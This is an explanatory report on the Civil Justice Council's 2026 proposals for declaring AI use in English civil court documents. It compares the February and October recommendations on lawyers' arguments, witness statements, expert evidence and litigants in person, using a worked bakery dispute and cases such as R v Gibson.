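Changes to civil procedure usually take effect in April or October. If the change took effect in April 2027, the committee would have only about five months from the publication of the final report to draft, consult and obtain approval, so October 2027 looks more realistic for the main text. Some parts may take longer, because the guidance on disclosure has to wait for the review of PD 57AD, and any rules for litigants in person for the CJC.

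Some online cases may need separate rules, because a practice direction under the CPR would not automatically apply to cases under the Online Procedure Rule Committee's rules. The Master of the Rolls also chairs that committee, which makes rules for certain online proceedings in the civil, family and tribunal systems, according to minutes of the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025). If Birss takes over all of these positions, he will be well placed to keep the two sets of rules consistent.

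The CPRC must also decide how the new rules apply to cases that have already begun. Northern Ireland's practice direction takes effect on 6 January 2027, about six weeks after Keegan signed it, and covers proceedings already under way. In England and Wales, the bakery's production manager might sign her statement in the spring, before the new rules start, and give evidence at trial in the winter. The committee could require her to add the declaration afterwards, which would be awkward if her solicitor had used AI to draft the statement when no rule required a declaration. Applying the requirement only to statements signed after the start date would be fairer, though for a year or so judges would hear some witnesses who had made the declaration and others who had not.

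The CJC has no power to set the committee a deadline, but it can return to the subject, and will have to when it considers litigants in person. Meanwhile, judges can give directions in their own cases. By 9 November, less than two weeks after the final report, one judge had told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI, according to So.

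## How did the proposals change between February and October 2026?

In February the working group wanted lawyers to declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of a witness's trial statement. By October it wanted the witness to make the declaration, which now also covered content that AI had only influenced. It had also dropped the idea of a rule on asking the court's permission to use AI, and added a proposal for a separate practice direction. Its position on lawyers' own arguments had changed little.

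### The consultation

The consultation opened with the interim report on 17 February 2026 and closed at midnight on 14 April, according to the Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026). Respondents could skip any question and could ask for their answers to be anonymous or confidential.

The Civil Justice Council listed 18 questions at the end of its interim report. Seven were about witness statements, including two on translation, and one was about experts. For most kinds of document, the Council made a proposal, asked whether people agreed, and offered an alternative. For pleadings, for example, it proposed no new rule, and the alternative was a declaration that the lawyer had used AI. A few questions were more general, such as whether the term "artificial intelligence" is clear enough to put in a rule.

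Carolino reports that Birss thanked respondents for their "many responses" in his foreword to the final report, but the press coverage gives no total or breakdown by profession. Respondents included Weightmans, a law firm that advises insurers, and the Association of Costs Lawyers, whose members specialise in disputes about legal costs. The Expert Witness Institute said the day after the consultation was published that it would also respond (Mosby, 2026, *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*).

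### Where respondents agreed and disagreed

In its update of 30 June, the CJC reported "a high degree of alignment across respondents" on lawyers' own documents, according to Legal Futures. The working group agreed with respondents that existing duties were enough.

If most of the respondents were lawyers, this consensus is weak evidence that lawyers need no new rule, because they would have had to follow it themselves. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) welcomed the result on behalf of insurers, whose law firms already use AI for research, chronologies and drafting.

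The Association of Costs Lawyers, in *ACL*, disagreed with the majority. It wanted an AI declaration on every court document, whether the author was a lawyer, a litigant in person or a costs draftsperson, who prepares bills of legal costs. The working group relied on lawyers answering to a regulator, but costs draftspersons may not have one. The February proposal dealt with them only indirectly, by requiring the document to name a lawyer who took responsibility for it.

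Respondents had "different views" about whether the courts needed new safeguards for witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's report on the consultation quotes the concern that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that are hard to see. The working group pointed out that many of these concerns were not new. A solicitor can embellish a witness's account without AI, and the courts already use statements of truth and cross-examination to deal with that. The group had not yet decided if making people disclose their use of AI would help the courts or only make cases more complicated.

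The group was less sure about a witness declaration in the summer than in February, but in October it recommended a broader one. The press accounts include no explanation for the change. In both February and October, the group's stated reason was that evidence should be in the witness's own words. That explains its concern about witness statements, but not why it decided that cross-examination and the existing statement of truth were inadequate.

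The update was clearer about expert evidence, for which the group was moving towards "proportionate transparency". The group also recognised that litigants in person raised separate problems.

### February and October compared

| Matter | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case | No new rule if the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it | No AI declaration; lawyers remain responsible under their existing duties |
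| Skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | No new rule, on the same condition | No AI declaration; lawyers remain responsible under their existing duties |
| Disclosure | No need for disclosure lists to mention AI | Possible guidance in the new practice direction, depending on the review of PD 57AD |
| Witness statements | For trial: a declaration that AI was not used to generate the content, made by the lawyer. Before trial: no new rule if the statement names a responsible lawyer | A declaration by the witness of fact that AI did not generate or influence the substance. No new rule for statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves, unless they are witnesses of fact |
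| Translation | Allow publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool and the other side can check the result | None reported |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any AI use that was not administrative, and names the tools | The expert declares AI use that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Naming the AI tool | Required of experts; an open question for other declarations | No general duty on lawyers |
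| Permission to use AI | A rule under which a party could apply for permission | No requirement to apply for permission |
| Litigants in person | Outside the inquiry; perhaps a separate report | The CJC and the CPRC should consider guidance urgently |

### From the type of use to its result

In February the group sorted uses of AI mainly by type, and nobody would have had to declare the ones it called administrative.

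The Civil Justice Council's interim report did not treat grammar correction the same way throughout. Its general definition classed grammar correction as administrative. But when the Council discussed PD 57AC, the stricter practice direction for the Business and Property Courts, it said that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar of a witness's account would appear to be going beyond the rules. For trial statements in the other civil courts, the only exception it mentioned was transcription. The bakery's solicitor could therefore have found support in the report both for and against running a grammar check on the production manager's statement. The Council acknowledged that the distinctions varied with the context, and asked respondents whether it had drawn them correctly.

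The October test is based on the outcome of using AI. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the group as saying that it focused on "the result of such use", whatever the tool.

The change affects how the declaration applies to transcription errors. The interim report noted that no general rule requires a lawyer to check an automatic transcript of a witness's words. Suppose the production manager says that the oven baked fifteen trays before it cut out, and the software types "fifty". Under the February proposal, the solicitor could have made the declaration truthfully, because she had used AI only to transcribe. Under the October test, the declaration would be false because AI has changed the statement's content, although the manager might sign it in good faith if she missed the error.

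The February definition of administrative uses already depended on whether the software generated "substantive content". The group kept that test but stopped relying on a list of harmless activities, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The reports of the July update don't mention any criticism of the February definition, so it is unclear whether respondents prompted the change.

Experts will probably have to make fewer disclosures under the new test. The February proposal would have made them explain every non-administrative use of AI, although the group doubted in the same chapter that experts should always have to disclose using it for research or to extract material from a large file. Under the October wording, they have to disclose such uses only if AI generated or influenced the substance of their evidence.

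### The witness signs instead of the lawyer

The group modelled the February declaration on the certificate that lawyers sign under PD 57AC. It wanted to extend part of this duty to the other civil courts, where the "relevant legal professional" would add the AI declaration next to the witness's statement of truth. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* described it as a declaration by "litigators", but the law firm CMS quoted a comment that read the CJC as saying "witnesses" should sign, and agreed.

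Lawyers and witnesses know different things about how a statement was written. The bakery's solicitor knows which software her firm used, but she may not know that the production manager polished her account with a chatbot the night before their interview. The October declaration covers how the statement was prepared, so the manager would have to ask the solicitor about the firm's software before signing it. Neither Carolino nor Legal Futures mentions a matching declaration from the solicitor. It would be sensible for the CPRC to require one, at least when the solicitor drafted the statement.

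The new declaration could also apply to more people. The February version covered only statements a lawyer had helped prepare. The October version applies to a "witness of fact", which on an ordinary reading includes the seller of the oven if he has no solicitor and gives evidence in his own case. But the group wanted the CJC to do more work on litigants in person, so the CPRC will need to say whether he has to sign the declaration in the meantime.

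None of the press accounts explains why the declaration moved from the lawyer to the witness. The change fits one theme of the consultation, the importance of the witness's personal recollection, because only the witness can say where her recollection came from.

### From five forbidden acts to "generated or influenced"

The declaration proposed in February would have stated that AI had not been used "for the purposes of generating" the statement's content. Generating included "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The declaration proposed in October would state that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content".

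The February wording was about the purpose for which somebody used AI, so an unintended effect on the evidence would not have made the declaration false. It was also about the text, so background reading with a chatbot would not have mattered if the witness then gave her account in her own words, but that reading might matter under the October wording.

The October wording may be more lenient in one respect. Suppose the solicitor uses AI to split the manager's long sentences into short ones without changing their meaning. That is rephrasing, which the February declaration ruled out. Under the October wording, she could argue that the substance is the same. The group's insistence on the witness's own words weakens that argument, but the October declaration does not clearly settle the point.

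The word "influenced" was probably added because of the responses. It is not in the February declaration, but the July update used "influence" to sum up respondents' fears about witness evidence.

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are already unsure what counts as influence, and that even routine preparation and research might. The February wording had a similar problem, since CMS thought "generating content" would need very clear guidance. But the February wording also listed five specific acts that people could check against. The CPRC could keep those as examples in the new practice direction.

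### Did the distinction between trial and other statements survive?

In February the group divided witness statements into three categories: statements not for trial, trial statements under PD 57AC, and trial statements in the other civil courts. Only trial statements would have needed a declaration. For the rest, the group proposed the same approach as for pleadings, with a named lawyer taking responsibility. It also offered a stricter alternative that would have limited undisclosed use of AI by lawyers to certain tasks, such as checking grammar or summarising the history of the case.

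The October report distinguishes between witnesses of fact and lawyers who prepare and sign a statement themselves. February's distinction between trial statements and other statements probably no longer applies, because Carolino, Local Government Lawyer and Legal Futures all describe the new declaration without limiting it to trial.

The February and October proposals would give the same result in many cases. Under both, the bakery's solicitor needs no AI declaration in her own statement asking for more time, but the production manager's trial statement needs one. The proposals differ on statements that ordinary witnesses make early in a case. Suppose the seller threatens to take the oven away before anyone has inspected it, and the bakery asks for an urgent order to stop him. The manager signs a statement describing the threat. That statement would not have needed a declaration under the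 February proposal, because it was not for trial, but it probably would under the October recommendation.

This would be an improvement because judges usually decide urgent applications on the documents, without hearing the witness cross-examined, so they have less chance to discover that a chatbot supplied part of the account. However, people have the least time to prepare urgent statements, and explaining another form to a worried witness would take up some of that time. CMS had already advised clients to avoid using AI in either kind of statement until there was further guidance.

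### What the group dropped and what it added

In February, the group suggested a rule that would let parties apply for permission to use AI, but would not require them to. It thought a party might have a legitimate reason to use AI and might want the court's approval. It accepted that parties could already apply for this, but believed that an express rule "may assist". New South Wales has something similar for exhibits to witness statements, though only in exceptional cases.

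The rule was gone by October, and the press accounts do not explain why. It may have been dropped because there was less that needed permission, since Carolino reports that the witness declaration would not prevent anyone from using a particular AI tool. But a witness who cannot sign the declaration may still need the court's help. If the production manager had a stroke and used AI to turn her notes into full sentences, she might be unable to say that AI had no influence on her statement, even if she was truthful and her evidence was important. Her solicitor could ask the judge to accept the statement anyway under the court's general powers. A sentence in the practice direction confirming this would spare the parties an argument.

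The press accounts no longer mention translation. At present, a witness statement in a foreign language needs an English translation, which the translator must certify as accurate. In February the group asked whether parties could instead use publicly available machine translation, provided that they named the tool and the other side could check the result. It considered allowing only lawyers to do this but thought that too restrictive, partly because people without a lawyer may be unable to pay a translator.

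The October declaration makes the question of machine translation more pressing. If a witness gives a statement in Polish and a machine translates it, AI has produced all the English text the judge will read. An accurate translation should not change the substance, so the witness could arguably still sign the declaration. But she may not know enough English to tell whether the translation is accurate.

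In February, the group saw arguments for and against having lawyers name the AI tool they used. A name might help the court confirm that the lawyer had used a recognised and trusted system, but it might also suggest that the tool, not the lawyer, was responsible for the content. The group's October decision not to impose a general duty on lawyers is consistent with the second argument and with its new focus on results. It is unclear from the accounts whether experts would still always have to name their tools, as the February proposal would have required.

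The new practice direction is the largest addition. In February the group proposed separate amendments to the existing rules on witnesses and experts, and thought guidance for lawyers was a matter for their professional bodies. By October it wanted the courts to publish their own guidance as well. The July update doesn't explain the change. It reported that lawyers' documents needed no additional formal requirements about AI, which is compatible with a practice direction that restates existing duties but gives little reason to write one.

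The responses most clearly changed the proposals on litigants in person. The group had tentatively suggested a further report, but after respondents asked for guidance, it called for urgent work.

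## Why would lawyers not have to declare AI use in their written arguments?

The working group wanted the court to know which lawyer is responsible for a document, but did not think the court needed to know which software the lawyer used. The bakery's solicitor could use AI to draft the particulars of claim, and her barrister could use it to draft the skeleton argument. Neither would have to tell the court, name the product or ask a judge's permission. The group set out its reasons in February and, according to Legal Futures, maintained its position in October.

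### The argument for relying on the lawyer

Lawyers who write statements of case and skeleton arguments answer to a regulator. A barrister who cites a fake case has failed in her duty to the court, whether she got it from a chatbot, a trainee's memo or her own notes. The Civil Justice Council therefore considered in its interim report that the important thing was to be clear about who takes professional responsibility. It took the same view of skeleton arguments, even though nobody signs a statement of truth for them.

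*Deploying Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* (2026), an academic response to the consultation, also argues that a court needs to know who is responsible for the words, whether they came from careful research, a trainee or a language model. It cites findings from the PROBabLE Futures project that legal practitioners feel personally responsible for AI-generated material. But those findings are about attitudes, and a lawyer who feels responsible may still not look up the cases.

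The working group also expected it would soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer had used AI, because software companies are building it into ordinary legal tools. A barrister's research database may use a language model to rank its results, her word processor may finish her sentences, and her email program may summarise the solicitor's instructions. She could honestly declare that she had not used AI and be wrong, and if she declared every possible use as a precaution, she would have to list most of the software in her office.

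A rule requiring lawyers to declare AI use would have to define which uses count. The Council listed some candidates: generating text that sets out facts, administrative uses such as spelling correction, and using research software to find sources or write legal argument. It feared that any statement beyond an acceptance of responsibility would raise more questions for the court and cause delay.

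Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation* (2026), written by its legal technology committee, predicted "satellite disputes" over how much technological help a lawyer must disclose. The seller's barrister might argue that the bakery's declaration was incomplete because the solicitor had not mentioned a tool that summarised her emails. The judge would then spend half an hour on the solicitor's software instead of the dispute about the oven. Some American courts already require declarations, so their experience can test this prediction.

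Judges had already received similar advice in October 2025. Under the judiciary's guidance, which the Council quoted, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, although this depends on the context. Until the profession is used to the technology, a judge may sometimes need to ask a lawyer to confirm that she has independently verified research from a chatbot, so lawyers should be ready to answer.

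### Naming the tool and asking permission

The working group worried that naming an AI tool might appear to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the product. If a skeleton argument named a well-known research service, a busy judge might trust the citations too much. If one turned out to be false, the barrister might say in defence that the product was reputable. But a large firm's choice of tool does not guarantee accuracy, as the invented insolvency rule at Pinsent Masons showed.

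The name of the AI tool a lawyer used is more useful after something has gone wrong. If a research tool misstates a limitation period, every lawyer who relied on it may have made the same mistake, and a regulator would want to find them. Once one mistake is discovered, the regulator can ask that lawyer which tool she used, without requiring thousands of others to name theirs in advance.

If lawyers had needed permission to use AI, a judge would have had to approve its use before there was any document to check, and a lawyer whose document later proved wrong could have pointed to the approval.

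A rule requiring lawyers to ask permission before using AI would also be hard to defend if a court could find them negligent for not using it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested in July 2026 that professionals could be sued for failing to use AI, according to Rose (2026), in *Law Society*. The Law Society replied that this would depend on whether a reasonable professional in the same position should have used it, and that it knew of no existing or planned duty on solicitors to use AI.

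### Would a declaration have prevented the mistakes?

A declaration could make a lawyer check her work before signing. The judge and the other side would also know to look more closely, and a lawyer who expects closer scrutiny may take more care.

The Council had some sympathy with the idea of such a warning for litigants in person, who do not have a lawyer's professional duties. But the lawyers in *Ayinde* had those duties and still cited fake cases.

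The known cases suggest that a declaration would have caught some mistakes and missed others. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI tools for research, so she would presumably have denied it in a declaration too. In *Al-Haroun*, the client did the research, so a declaration covering only the solicitor's own use of AI would have missed it.

If the two senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons who approved the letter had needed to sign a declaration, they would have had to ask the junior solicitor whether he had used AI, and his answer might have prompted somebody to look up the rule. The English cases contain no better argument for disclosure, and this one has little to do with warning the judge.

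A declaration of AI use becomes less useful to judges as more lawyers use AI. Suppose a court receives 100 skeleton arguments in a month, and five of them, all written with AI, contain a false authority. If lawyers declared AI use in ten of the 100, the judge could find all five by checking those ten, but if they declared it in 90, she would have to check 90. Declarations may do harm if judges start to trust documents without one, since people also misread cases without AI.

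A certificate of checking would be better than a declaration about AI. A named lawyer would confirm that she had read every authority in the document and that each one supported the point it was cited for. This would cover real cases cited for the wrong point, and nobody would have to define AI. Some lawyers would sign without reading the authorities, but they would be knowingly making a false statement to the court, which would be hard to excuse as carelessness.

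If the CJC wanted to go further, Birmingham Law Society preferred guidance stating explicitly that lawyers must independently verify all authorities, quotations, references and propositions before filing a document. The new practice direction could easily include that requirement, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee could add a certificate without contradicting the working group's decision on AI declarations.

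Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026), an opinion piece, raises the deeper problem that lawyers who delegate their thinking to AI remain responsible for judgements they may not have reasoned through. The bakery's barrister could read every case her software found and still never ask herself whether she was making the right argument. The court can sanction her afterwards because she is responsible, but neither that responsibility nor a declaration guarantees that she thought about the case. The judge will learn more by asking her a few difficult questions at the hearing.

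### What the lawyers' own bodies asked for

The Bar Council agreed with the CJC that documents such as statements of case and skeleton arguments needed no new court rules on AI. Lawrence Akka KC, who chairs its IT panel, pointed out that barristers must already follow the code of conduct of their regulator, the Bar Standards Board.

The Law Society wanted more disclosure, and called for "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to disclose AI use, or declare that there was none, in prescribed circumstances (Local Government Lawyer, *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*). It preferred introducing these gradually, with guidance and training, to changing the CPR immediately. *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use* (Sareen, 2026) reports that the Law Society also warned that disclosure rules would not be enough on their own.

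It is unclear whether the Law Society's "prescribed circumstances" included skeleton arguments or only evidence. If they included skeleton arguments, its view deserves some weight, because its own members would have had to make the declarations. The Bar Council's position was more convenient for barristers, but that doesn't make it wrong. The Association of Costs Lawyers, which wanted a declaration on every court document, was the clearest opponent of the working group's approach.

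The Law Society also wanted clearer guidance from the SRA on using AI in court documents and a review of the SRA's conduct rules, according to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*. It got some of what it wanted in October, when the working group called for guidance from the regulators and urgent work on litigants in person.

### When the client signs as well

Suppose the bakery's director signs the statement of truth in the particulars of claim. The solicitor's AI tool, working from the correspondence, wrote that the seller "confirmed an output of 400 loaves an hour", but he had written "up to 400" in his email. The solicitor is responsible for the draft, but the director has told the court she believes it. If she had no honest belief that it was true, she could face contempt proceedings. If she merely missed the change, the seller's barrister can still embarrass her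 with it at trial.

The director therefore has more reason than the judge to know that AI wrote the draft. Rose reports that, under the Law Society's October 2026 practice note, solicitors who use AI to inform or advise clients should make sure the clients understand where AI is being used. Sending the director the seller's email along with the draft would be even more useful, because she could then compare them.

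The statement of truth also makes the working group's distinction between argument and evidence less clear. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a party can use the facts in a statement of case as evidence at hearings before trial if the document is verified by a statement of truth. If the bakery asked for an urgent order to stop the seller removing the oven, the director could rely on AI-drafted facts in the particulars of claim without any declaration, but she could not truthfully sign the working group's proposed declaration if she put the same sentences in a witness statement.

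One reason is that lawyers have always drafted statements of case, and nobody expects them to be in the client's own words. This reason is strong at trial, where the client has to give evidence separately, but weaker at an urgent hearing, where the client may not give any. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) could address this by requiring a witness statement for any important disputed fact at such a hearing.

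Clients sometimes bring AI-generated material to their lawyers, as Al-Haroun did. The Law Society suggests that solicitors may want to encourage clients to disclose their own use of AI. This private disclosure avoids most of the problems with a public declaration, because the solicitor can act on it before anything reaches the court.

### Who is responsible at an AI law firm?

Garfield Law, an SRA-regulated firm, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim. The Civil Justice Council used it as an example in its interim report. A human lawyer oversees all the documents, and the SRA required the firm to designate regulated solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards.

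A florist might hire a firm like this because a hotel owes her £1,800 for wedding flowers. The platform would read her invoice and emails and draft the particulars of claim. She would sign the statement of truth, and the document would carry the name of a solicitor at the firm.

If the draft gives the wrong delivery date, the florist has vouched for a fact she was well placed to check, and the solicitor may also be at fault for not comparing the draft with the invoice. The solicitor is responsible if the draft claims interest under a law that does not apply, since the florist cannot be expected to know the law. The court cannot fine the software or refer it to a regulator. The firm might have a claim against a company that supplied a faulty platform, but this would not excuse the solicitor.

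An AI declaration would add almost nothing here, because every document from the firm would carry the same one. Requiring permission would be worse, because the florist would have to pay for a court application before her claim had started, and she might well give up on a debt of £1,800.

Firms may find it difficult to provide enough human oversight when software does the drafting. A solicitor who spent two minutes on each of 200 claims would work for almost seven hours, with barely enough time to open the invoices in each one. She would still be accountable for all 200. The Law Society warns in its practice note of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. It suggests treating AI output as sceptically as a trainee's work, but a trainee would not produce 200 drafts a day.

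Garfield Law had to meet specific requirements from the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) about who was accountable. An established firm that buys a similar tool does not need the SRA to approve the tool first, so the firm may face less scrutiny for the same use of AI.

### What the regulators say now, and what they would have to add

Carolino reports that the working group named regulators including the SRA, the Bar Standards Board and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the other legal regulators. The group's recommendation on training also covers any compulsory ethics training that these regulators introduce in future.

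Joint guidance would be useful because solicitors and barristers often work on the same case, as they did in *Ayinde*, but answer to different regulators. It could make clear who must check the authorities when one lawyer drafts a document and another files it, so that neither assumes the other has checked them.

The existing conduct rules forbid points that are not properly arguable, so a barrister must already form her own view of an argument, even if AI suggested it. In a warning notice on generative AI, the SRA has also reminded solicitors that they are accountable for its output, according to Solicitors Journal. Some solicitors had reported themselves to the SRA after relying on inaccurate AI material, and senior judges had alerted it to other possible breaches. But the notice contains no prescriptive requirements, so each firm must decide how to check AI output.

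The professional bodies give more practical advice, though they cannot discipline anyone. The Bar Council updated its guidance on generative AI in November 2025 and stressed the risk of hallucinations. The Law Society updated its guide in September 2025 to cover *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In its new practice note, the Law Society advises solicitors to match human involvement to the risk, with closer oversight of AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

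The practice note also allows solicitors who charge by the hour to bill for time spent reviewing and verifying AI output, but not for the time the task would have taken without AI. They therefore have no financial reason to skip the checks, but firms that charge a fixed fee do, because time spent checking reduces their profit. Regulators could usefully address this in guidance.

Regulators could also ask for evidence of checking before anything goes wrong. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) argues that firms will face closer scrutiny of whether they can show that they control the systems they use to deliver legal services. A simple record of who read each authority, and when, would help show that control. It would also let the bakery's barrister answer quickly if the judge asked whether anyone had read the cases in her skeleton argument.

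## What would a witness of fact have to declare?

The bakery's production manager would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substantive content of her witness statement. She would also sign the statement of truth, which covers whether she believes the facts but not where her account came from.

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee (CPRC) has not yet settled the exact wording of the declaration. New South Wales already has a similar rule, but in England and Wales the closest existing requirement is that witnesses should use their own words.

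### The rule on the witness's own words

At a civil trial, a witness's written statement normally replaces a full spoken account. The production manager's barrister will ask her to confirm that her statement about the oven's first run is true, and the seller's barrister will then cross-examine her. The judge will get most of her story from a document that her solicitor typed.

PD 32, the practice direction on written evidence across the civil courts, requires a witness's statement to be in the first person and, if practicable, in her own words. She must distinguish what she knows herself from what others told her, and name her sources. She must also say how the statement was prepared, for example by phone or through an interpreter. That could arguably include the use of an AI tool to write up the interview, although PD 32 does not mention AI.

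The words "if practicable" give lawyers a lot of freedom in drafting statements. Dolan and Hill (2026) point out in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that no rule makes witnesses draft their own statements. Police officers and solicitors often write them, and a lawyer may suggest a relevant subject the witness has left out. But nobody should use a witness statement to argue the case. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris*, a 2013 High Court case, Mr Justice Briggs found that the argument and commentary in one statement were an abuse and that the court should strike them out.

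The rules are stricter for trials in the Business and Property Courts. *Practice Direction 57AC* covers trial statements signed on or after 6 April 2021, but not affidavits (sworn statements) or statements for earlier hearings. If the bakery sues in the specialist commercial court in Leeds, the production manager must confirm that her statement contains only her own knowledge and recollection, in her own words. She must also say how well she remembers important points and whether documents refreshed her memory of them, and list the documents she looked at.

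These stricter rules are based on the premise that other people can easily change a witness's memory. Solicitors should therefore avoid leading questions, write as few drafts as they can, and be careful about showing a witness documents she did not see at the time. If they ignore this, the judge can strike out the statement, order a new one or make the witness give her evidence orally. None of these requirements apply in an ordinary county court trial, so a witness there does not sign a declaration about whose words are in her statement.

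### What the new declaration would add

The working group wanted witnesses' evidence to be "given in their own words", according to Legal Futures. In the Business and Property Courts, the declaration would mostly reinforce a promise that witnesses already make. Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* described the February version as a supplement to PD 57AC. The October version would make more difference in the county court, where witnesses would sign nothing else about the origin of their words.

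It would also treat software more strictly than solicitors. For example, the production manager might tell her solicitor the oven "never got properly hot at the back", and her county court statement might read "the rear of the chamber did not reach baking temperature". She could sign if the solicitor chose those words, but probably not if an AI tool did, even though the judge would read the same sentence.

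There is some reason to treat a solicitor's own rewriting differently from rewriting with an AI tool. A solicitor who rewrites a statement herself knows when she is changing what the witness said, and she has a professional duty not to mislead the court. With an AI tool, she can reword a whole statement in seconds without deciding to change anything. But a judge who cares about the witness's own words should care about both kinds of rewriting, and the new practice direction would be a good opportunity to remind solicitors of that.

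The bakery's solicitor would not have to make the declaration when she signs a statement in her professional role, such as one supporting her request for more time. But if she was at the meeting where the seller admitted that the oven was slow, she is a witness of fact about the meeting and would have to make the declaration. If one statement covers both, the simplest solution is to make the declaration for the whole statement.

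Solicitors could also use the exception to avoid the declaration. At hearings before trial, a solicitor may repeat what somebody else told her, as long as she names the source. The bakery's solicitor could have AI summarise the production manager's account and put the summary in her own statement, introduced by the words "I am informed by". The manager would not sign anything, and the solicitor would sign in her professional role. The CPRC should require a declaration for any passage that reports a witness's account of disputed events.

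### From the interview to the signed statement

The solicitor interviews the production manager about the oven's first run. The manager says, "It was the Tuesday, I think. Me and Dev was stood at the back with the door open, and it never got properly hot there, not that I saw." The table shows how the October test applies to what happens next.

| Step | What the solicitor has afterwards | Did AI generate or influence the substance? |
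|---|---|---|
| The solicitor records the interview | The manager's voice | No |
| Software transcribes the recording | Her words, if the transcript is accurate | No, unless an error changes the meaning |
| AI summarises the transcript | "The back of the oven did not get hot." | Yes, if the solicitor puts the summary in the statement; unclear if she only uses it to plan the draft |
| AI improves the grammar | "Dev and I were standing at the back with the door open." | Probably not |
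| AI rewrites the paragraph | "Throughout the first run, the rear of the chamber stayed well below baking temperature." | Yes |
| AI suggests a missing date | "Tuesday 3 March" | Yes, if the manager simply accepts it; unclear if it makes her check her own diary |

AI transcription has already caused concern in the family courts, although it looks like the safest use of AI here. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of these tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents". Software that tidies up speech might drop "not that I saw" as a verbal habit, when the phrase shows the judge that the manager was not watching all the time. The interim report had raised doubts about whether even AI-assisted transcription was compatible with PD 57AC. Letting the manager check the transcript against the recording would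 deal with most of the risk.

The summary leaves out Dev, who could confirm or contradict the manager's account. If the solicitor plans her draft from the summary, she may never ask about him, and the statement may not mention him. Every word in the statement could then come from the manager, even though AI had affected what the solicitor asked her. The October wording does not make clear whether an omission like this counts as influence, and the manager would have no way of knowing about the omission.

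Correcting "me and Dev was stood" doesn't change the facts, so the manager could probably sign. But it also makes her sound more formal than she is. After the February proposals, Hill Dickinson advised that AI should not edit or rephrase any part of a witness statement. That is still the safest advice, particularly in the Business and Property Courts, where witnesses confirm that the words are their own.

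The rewritten paragraph contains two claims the manager never made: that the problem lasted throughout the run and that the temperature was well below what it should have been. The solicitor can delete the paragraph and go back to the recording. The working group's test depends on the result, so the manager could then sign, as long as reading the paragraph had not changed what she remembers.

The date is the hardest case. Say the AI tool found 3 March in the maintenance log. If the manager accepts it because the computer is usually right about dates, the date came from AI. If she checks her diary and finds a note about the first run under 3 March, she has her own evidence, but she would not have looked for it without the suggestion. A solicitor could have prompted the same check by asking "when was this?", and nobody would object. It would be sensible to treat a question from an AI tool like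 one from a solicitor, and to object only when the tool supplies the answer.

### R v Gibson: the police officer's prompt

*R v Jerome Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, a criminal case decided on 22 September, shows the clearest kind of violation. The defendant had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked it to write a victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the sentencing judge how the crime affected them.

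The officer wanted the statement to put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing, and quoted the sentencing guideline. Dolan and Hill report that he also asked for the "most tear-jerking" version possible. The Court of Appeal called this use of AI "deplorable" and said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. By then the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation.

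The appeal on this point still failed. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only a few facts, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that she had said these things in her interview, and that the AI-written statement had not increased the 44-month sentence.

The case is useful for civil courts because the statement drew on a real interview, so a check for invented facts would have missed the main problem. The officer had asked for details to be selected and emphasised in a way that would lead to a longer sentence. The word "influenced" covers this well, but a declaration by the victim might not have revealed it, because she may not have known how the officer wrote her statement.

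Dolan and Hill blame the officer for corrupting the evidence more than they blame the technology. They suggest changing the statement of truth so that the signer confirms either that the statement is their own and not produced by AI, or that they used AI to assist. House of Lords committees recently introduced a requirement to disclose AI assistance in written evidence.

### A witness who refreshes her memory with a chatbot

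AI could also influence the production manager's evidence before anybody starts drafting. The night before her interview, she might tell a chatbot what she remembers about the oven and ask what could have been wrong. It replies that when burners are too small, the flame often cuts out and the back of the oven stays cool. The next day, she tells her solicitor that the flame kept cutting out, and the solicitor writes down her exact words without using AI.

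Whether she can sign the declaration depends on what counts as preparing the statement. Carolino, Legal Futures and Local Government Lawyer all describe the declaration as covering AI used in that preparation. On a narrow reading, preparation started with the interview, so her earlier use of the chatbot does not count. A broad reading would include her question to the chatbot about the oven, which influenced what she said. The broad reading fits the working group's reasons better, because she may now be giving the chatbot's explanation as her own memory.

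A witness may not be able to tell her own memories from what a chatbot suggested to her. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) cites an experiment by Samantha Chan and colleagues, who showed people a video of a crime and then had some of them answer questions from a chatbot, including misleading ones. These participants formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group. The researchers made the chatbot misleading on purpose, so the experiment shows that a chatbot's suggestions can distort memories, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots do this.

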